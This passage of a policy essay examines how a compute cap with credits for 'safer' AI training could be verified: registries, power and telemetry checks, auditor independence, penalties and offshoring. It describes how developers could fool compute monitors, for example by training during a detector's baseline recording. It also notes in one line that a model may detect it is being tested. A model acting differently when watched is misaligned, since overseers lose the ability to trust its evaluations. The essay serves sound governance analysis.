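| Cash prize | Fixed, and due only on success | Good for problems that nobody is close to solving | Hard if outsiders can verify the solution |
| Medal or leaderboard | Very low | Uncertain | Easy if the scores mostly measure capability |

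Grants to universities and prizes for specific problems look like better ways to fund additional safety research than a general tax credit. However, a credit doesn't require officials to choose the projects, which helps when companies understand the problems better than the government does. If a government uses a credit, it should limit the total cost and require publication.

### Combining a subsidy with the cap

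A subsidy for safer systems adds to whatever advantage they already have under the cap. In the fictional country, the half weight saves the developer of a 10-unit model $250 million. If the model had $1 billion in sales and customers got a 10 percent credit, the safer label could be worth up to $350 million. A false label would be worth just as much, so the fines would have to rise too.

The counting weight and the subsidy should have different jobs, as the tax and the research subsidy do in Acemoglu and colleagues' work. The counting weight can reward developers for the systems they build. The subsidy can pay for knowledge that other developers can use, such as a published method for proving that a system will shut down on command. A company gets no permit savings from giving such a method to its competitors, so the cap alone won't encourage sharing.

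The country could pay for these subsidies by selling its permits. Selling 100 permits a year at $50 million each would raise $5 billion, and 5 percent of that would provide $250 million for research. Any compute grants should come with permits from within the cap, or the total would rise. If the research leads developers to replace ordinary systems with safer ones, the regulator should also withdraw the permits this frees up.

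## Verifying claims and stopping double counting

A "safer" label worth $350 million will attract false claims, including attempts to claim the same credit twice. People call this "double counting", but European biofuel law uses that term for a lawful multiplier of two. Presenting the same litre of fuel for credit twice is fraud and is better called double claiming.

A multiplier and double counting can produce the same total. Suppose a developer trains 10 safer units. With a multiplier of two, the regulator's ledger shows 10 units with a value of 20, and anyone can divide the value by two to recover the real number. If the developer instead registers each unit twice with no multiplier, the ledger shows 20 units and no sign that only 10 exist.

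### Five false claims

The simplest false claim is underreporting compute. A developer that trains a 10-unit model but reports 8 units saves $100 million on permits. It could also report all 10 units but label ordinary work as safer, which earns the $250 million calculated earlier.

Two firms might each claim the whole of a joint safety project. One firm might also report a single project to both the permit registry and the tax office. Reporting to both may be acceptable, since a government may want to support the same work in two ways, but the government should decide this in advance.

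A developer with operations in two countries could register the same unit in both. It could also earn its credits honestly but keep them after the system changes, for example after a customer connects a certified narrow model to a general agent.

### One credit from measurement to cancellation

A registry can prevent some of these claims by tracking each credit from start to finish. In the credit version of the fictional country's scheme, every unit of compute needs a full permit, and each safer unit then earns a credit worth half a permit, or $25 million. A 10-unit safer model would go through six steps.

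1. **Measurement.** The data centre's operator records which chips worked on the training run and for how long.
2. **Certification.** An auditor confirms that the model belongs to the safer class and records its hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. **Serial number.** The registry issues ten credits. Each has a unique number linked to the model, the chips and the dates.
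4. **Transfer.** If the developer sells a credit, the registry changes the owner's name. A paper certificate has no value by itself.
5. **Use.** At the end of the year, the owner hands in two credits in place of one permit.
6. **Cancellation.** The registry marks both numbers as spent. If the auditor later withdraws the certificate, it also freezes any unspent credits from the same model.

A serial number stops an owner from using a credit twice, but it doesn't show that anybody did the work behind it. American biofuel credits are numbered, yet one fraudster sold 35 million of them without making any fuel. The link to particular chips is therefore the most useful part of the record, because no chip can run for more than 24 hours a day. If developers' claims for one chip add up to 30 hours of full use in a day, at least one claim is false.

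| False claim | Check that can catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute reported | Billing records, power meters, repeating part of the work | Small jobs hidden beside declared ones, and training at unregistered sites |
| Ordinary work booked as safer | Audit of the model and its training records, with a second audit of some models | A model that behaves well only in tests, or research that serves two purposes |
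| One project credited to two firms or programmes | A single entry for each project, with shares that add up to 100 percent | The same results presented as two different projects |
| One unit claimed in two countries | A shared ledger of chips and dates | Claims in a country that doesn't take part |
| Credits kept after a change | Comparison of the current model's hash with the certified one, and expiry dates | New tools that customers connect without changing the model |

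None of these checks would catch a developer that honestly measured its compute and passed every test but was wrong about how safe its model was.

### Ten units registered in two countries

Suppose the fictional country and a neighbour each cap the compute used inside their borders at 100 units, and permits have the same price in both. The neighbour also gives its own companies credits for safer training they do abroad. One of those companies uses 10 units of compute to train a safer model in a data centre in the fictional country, and registers the model in both countries.

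Auditors from both countries inspect the data centre, find 10 safer units and write accurate reports. Each country's registry issues 10 credits with unique numbers. The company uses one set to reduce its own permit bill and sells the other set in the neighbouring country for $250 million. Developers there can now use 5 more units of ordinary compute.

| Situation | Ordinary units in the fictional country | Safer units | Ordinary units in the neighbouring country | Total risk if a safer unit has a quarter of ordinary risk |
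|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds safer systems | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| One country issues credits | 95 | 10 | 100 | 197.5 |
| Both countries issue credits | 95 | 10 | 105 | 202.5 |

The safer model was supposed to lower total risk, but the second set of credits leaves it higher than if the company had never built the model. It doesn't matter much which country issues the credits, as long as only one does.

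The easiest remedy is for each country to grant credits only for compute that counts toward its own cap. A company that registered the model in both countries would then need 10 permits in each, and the credits would give back only 5. The second registration would cost it $250 million instead of earning that amount. This is a good reason to prefer a simple counting weight to separate credits when several countries have caps.

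Countries that want to credit work abroad need to compare their ledgers. They may not want to reveal which companies are training what, but cryptographic methods can find the entries that two lists share without disclosing the rest. Registries could use these methods to look for chips that appear in both ledgers on the same dates. A company could evade this by giving each country a different list of chips, so somebody would also have to confirm that the listed chips did the work.

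### What inspectors can measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has accurately described the computing it declares, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

Current rules do little to verify developers' claims or stop double counting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The quickest improvement would be to use cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and no single cloud company can see what a customer rents from its competitors.

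#### Electricity use

Every computation uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem to settle how much computing took place. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even the numbers themselves. A developer can run its declared work in an unusually efficient way and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most it could hide:

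hidden work ≤ (D × (e₁ − e₀) + s) / h

D is the declared work, and e₁ and e₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per unit of it. The uncertainty about cooling and other overheads is s, and h is the lowest energy use per unit of hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

For example, suppose a developer declares 10 units that could each have used between 1 and 1.4 gigawatt-hours. If hidden work needs at least 0.8 gigawatt-hours a unit and there is no uncertainty about overheads, the developer could hide up to 10 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 5 units. An inspector who narrowed the range for each declared unit from 0.4 to 0.04 gigawatt-hours would reduce this to half a unit.

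Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. When inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059.

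In the fictional country, a data centre with a capacity of 10 units a year could therefore hide at least 4.1 units from a simple meter, saving $205 million in permits. Under the strictest conditions it could hide at most 0.59 units, worth about $30 million. The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work took place.

#### Recognising hidden training

Inspectors can also try to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. Collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed method from another study added at least 1,200 percent to the running time. Their software identified training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but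 it detected only 43 percent of training hidden by one disguise that was new to it. The developer also controls the hardware and software that produce the readings.

A probe outside the chip is harder to tamper with. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached one to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector using only data from permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle), and it flagged any five-second period that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes, typically within 3 seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

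A developer could defeat this detector by secretly training a model while the inspector records the examples of permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 periods of training to 340 periods of permitted work made the detector completely miss a disguised training run. The detector raised no alarm, so an inspector would have thought it was working. Testing it on known training wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because it still flagged undisguised training.

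The experiment also used one small model on one chip, while the largest developers run many kinds of work on many thousands of chips. It is an encouraging first result, but inspectors couldn't yet rely on it to enforce a $250 million discount.

#### Recording everything that goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device would hash all the data passing through and give the hashes to the inspector, while the developer would keep the data. The inspector could later choose some hashes at random and have the developer submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the data fit the declared work.

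If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96 percent chance of detecting a developer that falsified only one record in a thousand. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A registry could choose which safer-compute claims to examine the same way, although with only a few dozen claims a year it should probably examine them all.

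Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. The device wouldn't prevent a developer from training a secret model inside the data centre, but it would make the model harder to get out. It also depends on physical security, since a developer could otherwise carry the model out on a disk.

Chips that count their own operations would be more convenient. Some Nvidia chips already have such counters, but the company designed them for finding software faults, and the AI developer can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough to use. A country that started its scheme in 2027 would have to do without them for most of the first decade.

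### What still rests on the developer's word

All these methods measure how much computing took place or whether it looked like training. They can't show whether the resulting model is safer. A chip may draw much the same current whether it is training a harmless protein model or a dangerous one. Kimpson's detector flagged even a training run that threw away everything the model had learned, because the chip did the same work.

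Repeating part of a training run can confirm which code and data a developer used. Experts must then decide whether the model belongs in the safer class, and they may disagree. Tests of the finished model are less useful if it detects that it is being tested. The training records are not independent evidence, because they come from the developer.

The purpose of safety research is harder still to verify, since only the researchers know what they hoped to learn.

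Splitting a training run can also hide it from inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the number of chips in use as weak evidence, because one operator can break a large job into smaller ones that don't look suspicious.

Instruments therefore do least to prevent the most valuable false claim, which is that ordinary work is safer work. The scheme depends on auditors, who have their own incentives, to prevent it.

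### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But a factory could buy an audit report for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely used them.

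Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial. The trial covered all 473 factories in two regions that had to get audits from private firms. Half of them kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
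- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The changes cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

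The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped by itself.

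#### American AI audit laws

California's SB 813 lets developers choose their auditors. According to the text on GovBuddy, an independent verification organization may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state must consider how applicants handle conflicts of interest and develop procedures for suspending or removing organizations that have such conflicts.

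A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. According to Mondaq, from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. An auditor must not assess its own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to affect its judgement. It must keep its records for ten years. If it breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

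These safeguards resemble the ones Gujarat had before the trial. Banning payment for a favourable result is useful, but an auditor who reports a problem this year may still lose the contract next year. SB 813 doesn't provide for assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund or having a second team repeat their work, and Mondaq's description of AB 1405 mentions none of these measures.

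AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar criticism of several American proposals. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Certifiers have also taken part in designing the rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version of SB 813 that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

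AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to assess risks carefully. This seems sensible for ordinary accidents, but a false credit may never lead to an accident or a claim. The fictional country could adapt the idea by requiring an insurer to guarantee each credit and buy the missing permits if the credit proved false.

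Others think the source of payment matters less. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* quotes Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, who said that "independence is not about who writes the check" but about whether auditors can tell the truth without consequences. That definition is reasonable, but losing a client is one of the main consequences an auditor has to fear. The loss is particularly serious in AI, where an auditor might have only three or four large clients.

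California may go further by placing verification organizations inside the offices of the largest developers. Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18 asked for recommendations on this by November 16, 2026. The arrangement would give verifiers a much better view of training records. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so the state should regularly move individual auditors between companies.

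The fictional country could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund for each application, the registry would draw an auditor by lot, and a second team would repeat one audit in five. Checking one audit against another would be harder than in Gujarat, because a technician can take another sample from the same chimney, while two competent teams may honestly disagree about a model's safety. It would therefore make sense to link auditors' pay to facts that a second team can check, such as the compute total and whether the auditor examined all the training data, rather than to the final judgement.

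### How large the penalty must be

A developer that makes a false claim keeps the gain if nobody notices. If inspectors detect false claims with probability p, the developer's average result is

gain − p × penalty

This is zero or less when

penalty ≥ gain / p

If relabelling a 10-unit model gains a developer $250 million and the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must be at least $250 million / 0.25, or $1 billion. That total includes the $250 million cost of buying the missing permits, so the fine itself would be at least $750 million.

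| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty for a $250 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $500 million |
| 1 in 4 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $2.5 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $12.5 billion |

With better checks, the penalty can be smaller. If a second, independent audit also has a one-in-four chance of finding the false claim, the chance that at least one audit finds it is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent, and the minimum penalty falls to about $570 million.

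Very large penalties can discourage honest developers from building safer systems, even when they deter false claims. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse one honest developer in twenty. With a $1 billion penalty, an honest developer would lose $50 million on average, a fifth of the discount. The regulator should therefore reserve the full penalty for deliberate deception. A developer that made an honest mistake would only have to buy the missing permits.

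#### Firms that can't pay

The formula fails if the developer can't pay the penalty. A start-up with $300 million in assets can't lose more than $300 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, its expected loss would be at most $75 million, against a gain of $250 million. Inspectors would have to catch more than 83 percent of false claims to deter it.

The regulator could hold back most of the credits until a second audit is complete, or require a guarantee from an insurer or a parent company. Either would be more practical than asking for a $1 billion deposit, which an honest start-up probably couldn't afford. Managers who knowingly sign false reports could also face prison, as they have in biofuel cases.

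Suspension from the safer class is a useful penalty for larger firms. A developer that saves $250 million a year by building systems that really are safer would lose $500 million if the regulator suspended it for two years. Suspension is a much weaker deterrent for a company whose claims are all false, because it has no legitimate savings to lose.

If the developer has already sold its false credits, someone has to replace them. Making the buyer replace them encourages buyers to investigate sellers, but buyers may then deal only with large, well-known developers. An insurer's guarantee would help small sellers with this too.

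#### Whistleblowers

Employees know what a project was for, so they can expose false claims that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues examine six verification methods, including chip features, external sensors and whistleblower programmes. They describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but expect developers to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

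If 20 people know that a safer label is false, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The minimum penalty for the 10-unit model would then be about $390 million. But colleagues influence each other, and Baker and colleagues point out that the result depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A manager who changes a few labels alone may have no witnesses.

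The regulator could pay informants a share of the penalty and protect them from dismissal. Auditors' employees need protection too. A June 2026 version of AB 1405, published by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from retaliating against staff who reported wrongdoing.

### When training moves abroad

A unit that a developer claims twice appears in two ledgers. Training can also move to a country without a cap, where no ledger records its units. If a developer trains a 10-unit ordinary model there, it saves $500 million in permits, and other developers at home can use the permits it would have needed. The home country still reports 100 units, but the real total is 110.

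Moving production is easier for AI than for most industries, because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it everywhere. The fictional country could respond by requiring permits for any large model that companies offer to its residents, wherever they trained it. Because its inspectors couldn't enter a foreign data centre without permission, they could assume that the model used as much compute as the largest known model of similar ability, unless the developer proved otherwise. These rules wouldn't help with a model that anyone can download, or with one that its owner uses only abroad.

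Several countries could apply the same cap and look for computing outside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that controlling new chips is feasible because so few companies make the chips or the equipment needed to produce them. Finding existing chips is the weakest point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the facilities that hold only 15 percent of the total. Its search concentrated on large facilities, so a government with intelligence agencies could probably find more.

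Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites are much harder to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them need more than nine months to use one unit. A developer would therefore need about eight hidden sites of that size to train a 10-unit model in a year, and would have to coordinate them without anybody noticing.

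That offers some protection today, but if efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, then in two years one hidden site could do what takes eight or nine sites now. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other controls. The countries would need to find existing chips early, while a dangerous training run still requires a large building.
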